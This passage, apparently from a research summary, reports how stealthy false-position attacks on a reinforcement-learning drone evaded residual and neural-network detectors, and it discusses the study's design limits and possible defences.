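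Four detectors that monitor the residuals, including CUSUM and a neural network, did little or no better than guessing on these attacks, with an area under the curve of 0.50 to 0.56 (guessing gives 0.5). The same detectors scored close to 1 on two of the three simpler attacks. Two neural networks that monitor the drone's estimated motion raised an alarm in only 10% to 15% of attacked flights. Panda had selected the attacks against only one residual test, so they did not evade the other detectors simply because they had been tuned against each one.

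The drone's design made the false positions more harmful. The drone works out where an obstacle is relative to itself by subtracting its own estimated position from the obstacle's position, so a 2-metre error in its estimate makes the obstacle appear 2 metres from where it really is. A drone that measured the distance to obstacles directly, with a camera or a laser scanner, might avoid many of these collisions.

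When the drone was under attack, its rewards averaged over a whole flight were lower than its critic had predicted, although single steps looked much the same with and without an attack. Havens and colleagues had used a similar signal to switch policies. This signal has the same weakness as theirs, since the reward includes the true distance to obstacles, which a drone under attack may not know.

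Panda tested only one policy, which had no special training against false readings, and left trials with other policies and on physical drones to future work. Its results are therefore evidence against relying on detectors alone, but they don't show how false readings would have affected a hardened controller or a recovery system such as SpecGuard, which has run on real vehicles.
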